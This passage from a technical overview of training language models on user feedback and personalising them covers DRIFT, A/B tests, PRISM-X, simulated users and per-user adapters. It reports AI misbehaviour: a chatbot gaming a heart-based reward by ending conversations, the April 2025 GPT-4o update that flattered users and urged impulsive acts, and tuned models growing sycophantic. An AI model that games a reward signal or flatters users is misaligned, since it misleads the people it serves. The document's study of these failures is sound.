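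Liu and colleagues suggest that users already spell out what they want in long requests, so a model that has learned to infer unstated wishes follows those requests less closely. The training method makes this plausible. If a user asked for a plot and then complained that the y-axis had no label, the model learned to label the axis in its first plot, which is a sensible default. But if a user complained that an answer was too short, the model learned to give longer answers to people who hadn't asked for them. Errors in detecting feedback may have added to the problem, since the automatic detector was right on only 55% of turns when it had to choose between positive, negative and no feedback.

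*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) got better results from complaints by using them to build pairs of replies. GPT-4 had found dissatisfaction in about 12% of 88,920 conversations and satisfaction in only 5%. In each pair, the "rejected" reply was one that had drawn a complaint. To get the "preferred" reply, the researchers showed the conversation and the complaint to the model they were training and asked it for an improved reply. They then trained the model on these pairs with Direct Preference Optimization.

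After two rounds, a model with 7 billion weights improved from 48.7 to 51.7 on WildBench, and one with 14 billion improved from 55.1 to 58.3. An alternative method, which used the replies that satisfied users as preferred examples, lowered the smaller model's WildBench score to 37.9. On AlpacaEval, the smaller model's win rate rose from 37.7% to 46.6%, but its length-controlled win rate rose only from 39.7% to 42.7%, so longer answers may explain much of that gain.

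These results show that users express dissatisfaction often enough to train on, but it is somewhat unclear how much the complaints themselves contributed. Because the rejected replies came from older versions of ChatGPT, the model may have improved partly by moving away from their style. The main comparison can't rule this out, since it doesn't include a model trained to reject older ChatGPT replies that nobody had complained about. Training directly on users' follow-up messages also raises questions about when and how to update a model.

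### A/B tests

In an A/B test, a team randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares how the two groups behave. Random assignment makes the groups similar, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the versions. But the test can only show effects on what the team measures.

Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which messages from Meta's chatbot would receive a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its scores correlated at 0.95 with changes in the real rate of hearts, but the model was poor at distinguishing factual responses from false ones. The researchers then trained two new versions of the chatbot partly on this score, with a small weight in one and a larger weight in the other, and tested both against a baseline with at least a million prompts each.

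The version with the larger weight received 28% more hearts. It also said "bye" in 2.8% of its responses, sometimes repeatedly, compared with 0.7% for the baseline. Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, so the model had learned to end conversations. Its score from a separate reward model for helpfulness fell by 16%, a decline that a team looking only at hearts would have missed.

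Rare signals also need very large tests. The version with the smaller weight received 9.7% more hearts, about 1,097 per million responses compared with 1,000. The 95% interval for that increase ran from 0.7% to 18.7%, even with a million prompts in each group.

Selection bias can remain even when users are randomly assigned to versions, if the new version changes who clicks. In the earlier example, a more cheerful assistant might lead 4% of satisfied users to click instead of 2%. The positive share of clicks would then rise from 44% to 62%, even though the same number of users were satisfied.

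### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of user reactions as a score is an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals at once, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changed how the model used memory, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

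Before launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and an A/B test suggested that the small number of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, as some were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and no evaluation in the launch process tracked it. OpenAI decided to launch the model based on the positive evaluations and A/B test, despite the testers' doubts.

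The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had noticed the problem, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data had probably amplified the shift. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It has not published a test that separates the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes.

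Data from another assistant support this explanation. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. Conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, often because the assistant validated whatever the user said, got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average when users had acted on the assistant's words and showed signs of regret. The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a franker reply, but the pattern is consistent with users rating answers by how they feel before the consequences are clear.

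OpenAI promised several changes:

- It would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and improve its other evaluations and A/B tests.
- Problems with personality, reliability, deception or hallucination could block a launch, even on the strength of testers' impressions and even when A/B results were good.
- Hands-on testing would carry more weight, and some users could volunteer to try new versions early.
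- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.
- It would give more weight to long-term satisfaction and give users more control over the model's personality.

A larger A/B test would probably not have caught the problem, because the test measured thumbs, side-by-side choices and usage, which are much the same reactions that had helped to train the model. The measurement most likely to have caught it is a direct test of sycophancy, which gives the old and new versions the same fixed set of requests where agreeing with the user is the wrong response. The set could include the student's reversed proof and a furious message the user is about to send to a colleague. People, or a judge they have checked, would count how often each version endorses the mistake.

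Such a test can be small. With 200 requests, a rise in wrong endorsements from 10% to 25% would be about four times its standard error. The team should also decide before the test how large a rise would stop the launch, so that it doesn't ignore a bad test result because the A/B results are good.

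## Scoring how well a model fits one particular user

Suppose two students, Ana and Ben, use the tutoring assistant. Ana prefers hints and Ben prefers full solutions. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a hint scores 2 for Ana and a full solution scores 0, while Ben's scores are reversed, so each student picks their favourite in sigmoid(2), or 88%, of comparisons. But both kinds of response average 1, so a reward model trained on the students' pooled choices predicts that people are indifferent between them. That is correct for the pool, where hints win half the time, but it doesn't help the assistant choose a response for either student.

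If a third student shares Ana's taste, a judge that always picks the hint will match 63% of the three students' choices overall. It will match only 12% of Ben's, and labels from more students like Ana won't raise that figure.

### Three ways to score individual fit

The most direct method is to ask the user to rate the model's responses. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) call this first-person evaluation in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*. In third-person evaluation, someone else judges the responses from a description of the user. Asking Ben gives the best evidence of what he prefers, but he will lose patience if asked to rate too many responses.

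A team can also predict the person's choice from a written profile or from past choices, and check the predictions against choices it held back. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) point out in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* that past choices are hard to learn from, because there are often only 5 to 15 per person and they come without reasons. Ben may have picked a solution because it was complete, or because he liked its layout.

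The cheapest method is a simulated user, a language model that plays the person and rates the responses. The team can't check these ratings against the person's actual choices unless it also asks the person.

### Predicting choices from profiles

Dong and colleagues gave GPT-4 the profiles of real people and asked it which of two responses each person had preferred. It was right 73% of the time on PRISM, a collection of ratings that 1,500 people in 75 countries gave to chatbot responses, and 64% of the time on answers to opinion surveys. It reached 95% on a set of Reddit posts, but that task was closer to reading comprehension than to predicting taste, because one of the two options openly reflected the profile, such as "I love hiking" for someone who enjoys the outdoors.

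The profiles may also have contributed little to the 73%, because people often prefer the same response. Ryan and colleagues kept only the PRISM choices on which five LLM judges strongly disagreed. Llama 3.3 70B predicted these choices correctly 53.9% of the time with the person's demographic details and 54.4% without them, so the details did not help where the judges disagreed. Examples of the person's past choices raised accuracy to 57.8%. An earlier version of the model had scored 72% in the test by Dong and colleagues. Ryan and colleagues' selection made the task hard for any LLM judge, so accuracy on ordinary requests would be higher.

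A judge can be more accurate if it answers only when it is confident. GPT-4 was right on 108 of the 120 PRISM choices for which it reported high certainty, but those were only about 12% of the total.

### What decision traces add

*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a record of how people reached their decisions would improve predictions. Thirty-two trained annotators compared pairs of responses for helpfulness, harmlessness or both, and could also answer "neutral". For each quality, 21 people judged 100 pairs apiece, giving 4,200 judgements in all.

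The researchers collected two kinds of decision trace. Interface records show what each annotator opened, in what order and for how long. Spoken reasoning was recorded as annotators watched a replay of their own session and explained each decision. A language model then received one to eight of an annotator's judgements, with or without the traces, and predicted that annotator's answers on 60 other pairs. These are the average accuracies across four models. Guessing would give 33.3%.

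| Information about the person | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Past judgements | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Judgements and interface records | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Judgements and spoken reasoning | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| All three | 46.9% | 51.0% |

Spoken reasoning improved the results, but interface records made them worse. The setup that He and colleagues recommend, Claude 3.5 Sonnet given eight of a person's judgements and the reasoning behind them, reached 58.1% for harmlessness and 55.8% for helpfulness, 9.9 and 5.8 points higher than the same model with no information about the person.

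Some of the improvement came from using each annotator's own examples. When the researchers replaced them with another annotator's, average accuracy fell by 2.8 points for harmlessness and 4.4 for helpfulness. But the method did not significantly beat a program that always gives each annotator's most frequent answer. When an annotator disagreed with the majority, the method predicted their answer 37% of the time for harmlessness and 36% for helpfulness, only a little better than guessing. Annotators who often chose "neutral" were the hardest to predict, especially on helpfulness.

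In principle, traces have an advantage over profiles. A profile might say that Ben is 19 and studies engineering, while his spoken reasoning could reveal that he rejected a hint because he had already tried that step. However, the baselines in He and colleagues' study do not include a judge with a written profile, so the study doesn't measure this advantage. Spoken reasoning also takes about five times as long per item to collect as interface records.

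A user's next message may provide similar information and be easier to get. In a test with five users of role-playing chatbots, *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) gave a judge rules written for each user and asked it to predict which of two ratings by that user was higher. It was right 55.1% of the time, and 61.3% when it could also see the user's reaction. When it saw the reaction but had general rules instead, it was right only 50.7% of the time.

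### PRISM-X: asking the same people two years later

The largest of these tests to ask people about models adapted to them is by Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*. They invited back 530 of the PRISM participants, from 52 countries, almost two years after those people had rated chatbot responses. Each participant talked to four models without knowing which was which:

- **Base:** Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, as its developer released it.
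- **Pooled tuning:** the same model after preference optimisation on everyone's PRISM ratings.
- **Individual tuning:** the same kind of training, in which the model also learned a short numerical code for each person.
- **Prompting:** an 8B or 70B Llama model with either the person's demographic details or those details plus a summary of their preferences in its instructions.

Participants completed four rounds: one on any topic, one on their values, one on something controversial and one on emotional wellbeing. In each round, they wrote one opening message, saw replies from all four models and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100, and stated the most they would hypothetically pay for a weekly subscription, up to $10.

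| Measure | Individual tuning | Pooled tuning | Base | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite first reply | 31.8% | 28.5% | 22.0% | 17.7% |
| Odds of ranking first, relative to base | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Rating, difference from base | +5.8 | +4.3 | 0 | −3.6 |
| Weekly price, difference from base | +$0.43 | +$0.33 | 0 | −$0.22 |

Both tuned models clearly beat the base model and prompting on every measure in the table. The individually tuned model did only slightly better than the pooled one. Its average rating was 1.5 points higher on the 100-point scale, a statistically significant difference, but the difference in final rankings was not significant.

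Changed tastes are probably not the reason, since 92% of participants agreed that their written preferences from 2023 still applied. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people share many preferences. They add that the pooled model may fit someone who returns to the same topics well, because it has learned what people who ask about those topics tend to like.

Reply length is a simpler explanation for the poor result for prompting. The prompted model's first replies averaged 262 characters, compared with 306 for the base model and 355 for the tuned models, and every extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57. After the researchers adjusted for length, prompting was no longer significantly worse than the base model in the choices and rankings, while the individually tuned model was still significantly better. The prompts were also basic and the models small, so the result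 is weak evidence of how well prompting works with the best current models.

Tuning also changed how the models behaved. GPT-5.4 graded their responses from 1 to 10 on several traits. The tuned models scored 0.50 points higher than the other two models for sycophancy, 0.46 higher for specificity, and 0.63 higher for relationship-seeking, which means acting like a friend and encouraging an emotional bond. Repeated grading gave very similar scores, though that shows only that the grader was consistent.

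Participants rated responses higher when they were more specific, sycophantic or relationship-seeking, even after adjustment for length. Each extra point of specificity was associated with a rating 4.9 points higher, compared with 2.3 for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking. Multiplying these figures by how much tuning changed each trait suggests that specificity accounts for about 2.2 points of the tuned models' advantage, sycophancy for 1.1 and relationship-seeking for 0.7. These are rough estimates from correlations, but they suggest that much of the advantage came from more useful answers and some from flattery.

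Even when users judge models themselves, the result depends on how their preference is measured. The model a participant rated highest was also the one they would pay most for in 72% of cases. But their stated favourite was the model they wrote to first, or the one they wrote to most, in only about 30% to 39% of cases.

### The same experiment with simulated users

Kirk and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. It received the person's demographic details, their description of how an AI should behave, and a statement of their values. In one version, it ranked the four models after reading the person's real conversations. In the other, it held its own conversations before ranking them.

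Overall, the simulated users ranked the four models almost correctly. Their estimates of the models' strength had a correlation of 0.99 with people's estimates when they read real conversations and 0.98 when they held their own. A high correlation is fairly easy to get with only four models, one of them clearly weaker. The simulated users that read real conversations also wrongly ranked pooled tuning above individual tuning, the comparison that matters most for personalisation.

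The simulations did much worse at predicting individuals. As a benchmark, the researchers checked how well each participant's ranking matched the order of their own ratings in the same round.

| Source of the ranking | Kendall correlation with the person's ranking | Identified the person's favourite |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own ratings | 0.57 | 68.8% |
| Simulated user, reading the person's conversations | 0.22 | 40.1% |
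| Simulated user, holding its own conversations | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| Random order | 0 | 25% |

The odds in the earlier table imply that participants ranked the individually tuned model first about a third of the time. Always guessing that model would therefore have identified participants' favourites about as often as the simulated users that held their own conversations did.

Position bias caused some of the errors. People ranked the model in first position best 24.1% of the time and the model in last position best 28.6%. For simulated users that held their own conversations, the figures were 44.9% and 7.2%. Randomising the order largely removed this bias from the overall ranking, but not from individual predictions.

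The simulated users also behaved differently from real people in conversation. They averaged 3.4 for sycophancy on the same kind of 1-to-10 scale, compared with 1.2 for real people, and 2.3 for natural, informal writing, compared with 7.3. The simulated users preferred safe debates such as remote work and universal basic income, while only real people raised abortion or the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

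These differences affected the models under test. When a user became more agreeable, the model tended to become more sycophantic in its next reply in real conversations, but slightly less sycophantic with simulated users. A team that tested only with simulated users could therefore miss a pattern in which the user and the model increasingly flatter each other.

GPT-4o was already old when the study appeared, and the researchers gave it only a simple description of each person. But more information does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave language models each person's answers to more than 500 questions and compared these "digital twins" with the real people on 164 outcomes in 19 new studies.

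The 500 answers improved the twins' predictions only slightly. The twins' average accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.746 for a model given only demographic details, 0.734 for a model given no information about the person, and 0.629 for random answers. The measure gives partial credit for near misses, so answering 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answered 5 counts as 0.83. Correlation across people, which shows whether the twins captured how one person differs from another, was 0.20 for the full twins, 0.15 with only demographic details, and 0.08 with no information.

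Making a simulator sound more like a user also doesn't necessarily make it react more like one. *UXBench Pro* (2026) gave simulators examples of a user's earlier writing. The examples made the wording more realistic for 11 of 12 models, but only three of the ten models with complete results got better at giving explicit feedback when the real users did.

The choice of simulator can also change the result. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) kept the assistant the same and replaced one Claude model with another as the simulated user, which changed the assistant's success rate by nearly 9 percentage points. Using several simulators would reveal this instability, but agreement among them would not prove them right, because models may agree when they share an error (*Wrong Together*, 2026).

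### Why published agreement figures differ so much

Some studies report that LLM judges of personalisation agree with people about 90% of the time. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (Li, Zhong and Kamalloo, 2026), nine computer science graduate students made 419 comparisons. They read a profile compiled from a stranger's social media posts and chose the response that was more personalised and useful. An LLM judge with the same profile agreed with the students' majority 90% of the time (kappa = 0.80).

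That shows the judge reads profiles much as the students do. Nobody asked the people who wrote the posts. The students and the judge could both reward a response for mentioning something in the profile that the person would have found irrelevant. Li and colleagues found an example of such over-personalisation, in which a model answered a question about hazardous incidents by relating it to the user's interest in *Barbie*.

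Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, report a similar figure for invented users. Six graduate students compared answers to programming problems as a beginner or an advanced developer would, and agreed with LLM judges 89% of the time on the original prompts. The main finding comes from prompts rewritten to suit each user. For the beginner, rewriting raised GPT-5.1's win rate against the smaller GPT-OSS-20B from 3% to 77%. Agreement between students and judges was low on the rewritten prompts, and the sample was too small to be conclusive, so it is unclear whether real beginners' preferences would change in the same way.

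*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) adapted advice to people's values and reported much lower figures. In its first test, 52 people graded how well the reasoning in a response supported its advice. Kappa was 0.21 between the LLM judge and a person, and 0.10 between two people. In the second test, 51 people rated how strongly a response expressed particular values, and their ratings correlated with the LLM's at 0.48.

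The instructions told participants to ignore whether they agreed with the advice, so they were not judging how well it suited any particular person. The researchers used participants' answers to a questionnaire about their own values only to choose which scenarios to show them. These figures are therefore not evidence that LLM judges are bad at assessing personal fit. Kappa may also be low because most grades were high, with an average of 4.0 out of 5 from people.

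| Study | Who judged | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 9 graduate students | Fit to a stranger's written profile | 90% agreement with the LLM judge |
| Itzhak and colleagues | 6 graduate students | Fit to an invented programmer | 89% agreement with LLM judges, original prompts only |
| Poole and Jahanbakhsh | 52 participants | Quality of reasoning, for nobody in particular | Kappa of 0.21 with the LLM judge |
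| Poole and Jahanbakhsh | 51 participants | Values that a response expresses | Correlation of 0.48 with the LLM |
| Dong and colleagues | Crowd workers and GPT-4 | A real person's survey answer, from a profile | Workers right 63% of the time, GPT-4 62% |
| He and colleagues | 32 annotators | Their own preference among three options | Best setup right 56% to 58% of the time |

Only the last two rows compare a prediction about a person with what that person chose. Crowd workers who read the profile did no better than GPT-4, which suggests that the profile was the limiting factor.

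### What a benchmark built on profiles or simulated users can establish

If Ben's profile records that he prefers full solutions, a benchmark can test whether the assistant gives him one. This test is useful because an assistant that ignores a clear instruction will not suit him. But a high score would not show that Ben is happier with the assistant. He may want hints in the week before an exam, and neither the profile nor a simulated Ben would reflect that.

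Simulated users can also give a first indication of which of several very different models people will prefer, if the answers appear in random order. Evidence from Kirk and colleagues suggests that simulated users can't reliably show whether adapting to individuals beats training on everyone's preferences, because the difference is small and one version of the simulation got it backwards.

Benchmarks that seem to measure real people's preferences can also include simulated ones. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) added preference labels generated by language models to PRISM, giving 50 for each prompt. A method that does well on such labels has learned to match a language model's predictions of what these people want. Even when labels come from real choices, some of the score may reflect general response quality. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that reward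 models beat chance even without the user's profile.

To claim that a model fits individuals, a team needs choices that those individuals made themselves and that it did not use for training. It should compare the model's predictions with four simpler baselines: a judge that knows nothing about the person, the person's most frequent answer, a prediction from another person's history, and a fixed ranking based on everyone's preferences. It should also ask people to judge some pairs again later, because no method can be expected to match their choices more often than they repeat them.

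The test also has to be large. In PRISM-X, people chose the first reply from individual tuning as their favourite 3.3 percentage points more often than the one from pooled tuning, and even with 1,984 error-free rounds the difference was only borderline statistically significant. With 50 people and four rounds each, the standard error of that difference would be about 5.5 points, so a study of that size could easily find the opposite.

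## Choosing where to store what is learned about a user

Suppose that after Ben has used the tutoring assistant for a month, it is clear that he wants full solutions most weeks but hints in the week before an exam. The team could save this as text and add it to the prompt. It could also train a vector that represents Ben, train an adapter on his conversations, or give him his own copy of the whole model.

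The sizes below are for a model with 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and 8 billion weights, at 16 bits (2 bytes) per number.

| Where the information is | How it gets there | How to change it | Size per user | A million users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written profile of 500 tokens | The user or a model writes it | Edit the text | About 2 KB | 2 GB |
| User vector, 8 × 4,096 numbers | Training on the user's data | Train it further | 66 KB | 66 GB |
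| Rank-8 adapter on two matrices per layer | Training on the user's data | Train it further | 8.4 MB | 8.4 TB |
| Full copy of the model | Training on the user's data | Train it further | 16 GB | 16,000 TB |

The adapter's two thin tables for each matrix together hold 65,536 weights. With two matrices in each of 32 layers, the adapter has 65,536 × 2 × 32, or about 4.2 million, weights. A million such adapters would fit on one large hard disk, so storage alone does not rule them out. Full copies of the model would need far more storage, and a server would have to load 16 GB before it could answer each user.

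### Text in the prompt

A written profile is a short summary, such as "Ben prefers full solutions, but hints before exams". A retrieved memory is a record of an earlier interaction, which the system usually finds by searching for records similar to the current request. The model reads this text together with the request.

Text works with any model, including one the team can't train, and an edit takes effect at the next request. Text also records exact facts and conditions well, such as "before exams". It captures tastes less well when they are hard to put into words. For example, Ben may like a rhythm of explanation that he would recognise but couldn't describe.

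Text takes little space to store, but using it takes much more memory. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of the size in the table, keeps two lists of 1,024 numbers in each of its 32 layers for every token it has read. At 2 bytes per number, that is 131 KB per token, so a 500-token profile takes up 66 MB of the server's fast memory during a conversation. Ben's adapter would take up about an eighth of that.

Giving the model more text about a user doesn't always help either. *Beyond Retrieval* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used LaMP, a benchmark that tests how well a model reproduces what particular users did. When the model predicted the star ratings that users gave to products, its average error was 0.420 with one retrieved record, 0.375 with two and 0.393 with four. With a written profile and no retrieved records, the error fell to 0.304. But when the model sorted news articles into categories,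 it was 80.3% accurate with four records and 78.7% accurate with the profile, so a team has to test which form suits its own task.

### When to stop adding records

The right number of records also varies between requests. The assistant may need only the record that Ben likes full solutions when he asks for the derivative of x², and it probably needs none when he asks for the capital of Peru.

Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is Personal*, trained a small model, called a controller, to decide this for each request. It starts with an empty profile and a pool of retrieved records. At each step, it estimates the value of stopping and the value of adding each remaining record:

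net value = improvement in the answer + β × benefit specific to this user − λ × tokens added to the prompt,

where β and λ set how much the last two terms count. The estimate for adding a record covers the best profile that could follow from it, so the controller can choose a record that is useful only in combination with another. It stops when stopping scores at least as high as every addition.

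Suppose an empty profile has a value of 0 for Ben's request, and a record of him asking for a full solution raises the value to 0.30. The controller adds that record. A second, similar record would improve the answer by 0.01 but add a 0.03 penalty for the extra tokens. That would lower the value to 0.28, so the controller stops at one record.

To train the controller, Liu and colleagues used past requests where they knew what the user had written or chosen. They measured the improvement from a profile by how much more probable it made that output. To measure the benefit specific to the user, they replaced a record with a similar one from someone else and compared the improvements. Ben's old question about integrals might help only because it is a good example of an integral problem, in which case a similar question from anyone else would help as much.

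The method beat eight alternatives on all six tasks, but by small margins. With Qwen3.5-9B as the main model, it correctly predicted which of two papers a researcher would cite in 68.6% of cases, compared with 67.1% for the next best method.

### A learned vector for each user

A user vector takes the place of a few words at the start of the prompt. Training adjusts its numbers until the model's responses fit the user's choices. The vector can therefore capture tastes that the user never stated, but people can't read it.

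Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, developed a way to learn such vectors called P-DPO, a personalised version of Direct Preference Optimization. Each user i has a vector

e_i = e_0 + o_i,

where e_0 is common to everyone and o_i is that person's offset. In another version, each user's vector is a weighted mixture of a few shared vectors, so someone with only a handful of recorded choices can benefit from what the model has learned about people with similar tastes. A new user gets e_0. If users have also described themselves in writing, the model reads the description as ordinary text.

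For each recorded choice, let π be the probability that the model in training gives to a response, and π_ref the probability that the original model gives to it. The model's preference for the chosen response when it reads a vector e is

m(e) = β × [log(π(chosen | e) / π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected | e) / π_ref(rejected))],

where β now controls how far the model may move from the original. The loss that training reduces is

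loss = −α log sigmoid(m(e_i)) − (1 − α) log sigmoid(m(e_0)).

Each term is small when the model agrees with the user. The model is given that user's own vector in the first term and the generic vector in the second. The second term keeps the model useful for people it has no information about. The setting α, between 0 and 1, balances the two terms.

Suppose Ben chooses a solution over a hint, and m is 2 with his vector and 0 with the generic one. The penalties are 0.13 and 0.69, so the loss is 0.41 when α is 0.5. Ana's opposite choice moves her offset the other way, and the two students' effects on the generic term largely cancel. If both prefer a correct answer to a wrong one, their choices push the generic term in the same direction, so the model learns that preference for everyone.

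Li and colleagues report that on three tasks, P-DPO fitted individual preferences better than ordinary preference training or prompting. The gain with real users may be small, since the PRISM-X participants rated a model with individual codes only slightly above one tuned on everyone's ratings. The model learns to use the vectors during training, so a team that switches to a new model has to retrain every user's vector. The same is true of adapters, so there is good reason to keep the original records.

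### TAP-PER: one small personal part and a large shared part

TAP-PER, the system that Cao and colleagues built, puts two learned signals in front of each request. One is a personal prefix of 8 × 4,096 numbers, which represents the user's lasting preferences. The other comes from the user's history. A shared network gives each past record j a score,

score_j = relevance to the request − λ_t log(1 + time since the record) − λ_o log(1 + number of places back in the history),

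and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. It then combines the records in those proportions, converts the result into another 8 × 4,096 numbers and adds these to the personal prefix. Training sets λ_t and λ_o, so the model learns how quickly old records should lose influence. A shared adapter helps the model to make use of both signals.

Each user's prefix in TAP-PER has about 33,000 trained weights, roughly 130 times fewer than the 4.2 million in a personal adapter. (Cao and colleagues describe an adapter on four matrices per layer, but 4.2 million is the count for two.) TAP-PER also has about 205 million trained weights that all users share. In total, it needs fewer trained weights than personal adapters once there are more than about 50 users, and at 1,000 users it needs 5.7% as many.

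The storage saving is much smaller if you include the user's history. TAP-PER keeps a vector of 4,096 numbers for every past record, which takes about 8 KB. For a user with 1,000 records, the vectors take 8.2 MB, almost as much as an adapter.

With Llama 3.1 8B, TAP-PER outperformed every method it was compared with on all six LaMP tasks. It correctly predicted the tags users gave to movies 75.1% of the time, compared with 67.9% for personal adapters and 59.5% for the same model without any information about the user. These users were the most active in the data, and matching their past behaviour does not necessarily satisfy them.

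For a new user, the system sets the personal prefix to zero and relies on the shared network, which can use whatever history the person brings. If there is no history, the person gets the general model. Cao and colleagues tested this on people whose data was not used to train the prefixes. When the system wrote titles for research papers, the word overlap with the researcher's own title (ROUGE-L) was 0.535, compared with 0.480 for the model without personal information and 0.485 for the best prompting method. The gain on movie tags was only about two percentage points. Training the personal prefix on one or two examples can be unstable, so Cao and colleagues recommend waiting until enough reliable interactions have accumulated.

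They also replaced between 10% and 30% of the feedback with random errors and updated only the personal prefix. At 30%, the ROUGE-L score for titles fell from 0.476 to 0.468, and the F1 score for movie tags stayed at about 0.63. This suggests that occasional misclicks do little harm. Random errors tend to cancel out, though, so the test is weak evidence about errors that all point the same way, such as those from a user who regularly rewards flattery.

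### Personal adapters and full copies

A personal adapter is a small set of added weights fine-tuned on one user's history. Because it changes the model's calculations in every layer, it can in principle represent more than a vector can, including writing style and habits of reasoning. In practice, the results are mixed. The personal adapters that Cao and colleagues tested did well on movie tags, but on titles they scored 0.502 for shared single words (ROUGE-1), slightly below the 0.512 of the model without personal information. Combining methods can also give worse results than using an adapter alone: adding a retrieved record to the prompt lowered the adapters' accuracy on movie tags from 67.9% to 54.2%.

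A service can also share a few adapters among all its users instead of making one for each. In *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained a few adapters, each for one way of helping. For tutoring, one adapter explains and demonstrates, and the other asks questions and lets the student reason. A small classifier, called a router, reads the conversation and picks an adapter before each reply. This suits Ana and Ben well, and storage doesn't grow with the number of students. But the router reads only the current conversation, so it would have to infer Ben's preference again in each new conversation unless the service also stored it. The students in the experiment were simulated, and a language model judged how well the replies suited them.

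Full copies of the model make sense mainly for users with a great deal of data. In *Guardian Angels*, Gwern (2025) expects adapters to match full fine-tuning at first but eventually fall behind, because he imagines users who generate billions of tokens. Ben's few hundred conversations would fit easily into an adapter.

### Serving many adapters at once

Servers save time by processing many users' requests together, as a batch. With adapters, a layer that receives the input x_i for user i calculates

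W x_i + B_i A_i x_i,

where W is the shared table of weights and A_i and B_i are the two thin tables in that user's adapter. The first part uses the same W for everyone, so the server can do it for the whole batch in a single multiplication. As *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) explains, the second part can't join that multiplication because every user has different tables. It adds only about 0.4% to the arithmetic for each adapted matrix, but fetching and multiplying many small tables is inefficient.

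*LoRazor* (2026) summarises several remedies. Punica uses special code to handle different adapters within one batch. S-LoRA manages the adapters and the model's memory of each conversation in one shared pool. dLoRA switches between keeping adapters separate and merging them, which means adding B_i A_i to W in advance. Merging removes the extra work, but that copy of W then serves only one user. LoRazor itself stops using an adapter partway through a response to reduce the load.

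Memory also limits how many adapters a processor can hold. On a processor with 80 GB, the shared model takes 16 GB, so at most about 7,600 adapters of 8.4 MB each could fit, even if nothing else needed space. With a million users, most adapters must be kept in slower storage, and loading one delays the first word of the reply. The server also has to process a common instruction, such as the tutoring service's rules, separately for each user's adapter, whereas with text memories it can reuse that processing across users, provided the rules come first in the prompt.

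Published speeds are a poor guide to how much computing this would take. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examined 62 systems, 27 of which had been compared with vLLM, a popular serving program. Their reported gains in throughput ranged from a few percent to 57.9 times. But the papers used "vLLM" to refer to at least five different baselines. Seventeen papers used the program's own support for multiple adapters, six used a model with the adapters merged in, and three used the base model with no adapters.

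The tests were also small. Half of the systems that gave a figure used 20 adapters or fewer in their main experiment, and only ten reported any run with 1,000 or more. Kliukovkin found no public record of real language-model traffic that shows which adapter each request used. Among 7,051 public adapters, the most popular 1% received 30% of downloads, and a server can keep such popular adapters in fast memory. Personal adapters would not be popular in this way, since each has one user. A team should therefore measure speed on its own traffic, with as many adapters as it expects to have active at once.

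TAP-PER avoids much of this problem because all its users share one adapter. Computing the signal from 1,000 past records took about 1 millisecond, while Llama 3.1 8B took 108 milliseconds to produce its first token from a 1,024-token prompt.

### Privacy and deletion

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people have their personal data erased without undue delay in certain cases, such as when they withdraw consent and the company has no other legal ground for using the data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, said in a December 2024 opinion that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Regulators have to consider how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from it, directly or by asking it questions. An adapter trained on Ben's conversations and filed under his account would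 be hard to call anonymous, so a team should plan to delete it on request.

Text is the easiest form to inspect and edit. Ben can read his profile, correct it and delete a line, although the service must also delete the underlying records and any summaries that repeat the deleted information. He can't read a vector or an adapter, but the service can delete the whole file. If he wants the service to forget a single conversation, it can train a new adapter on the remaining records. In timings by Cao and colleagues, training an adapter on 200 records of news headlines took 76 seconds, so retraining is quite practical.

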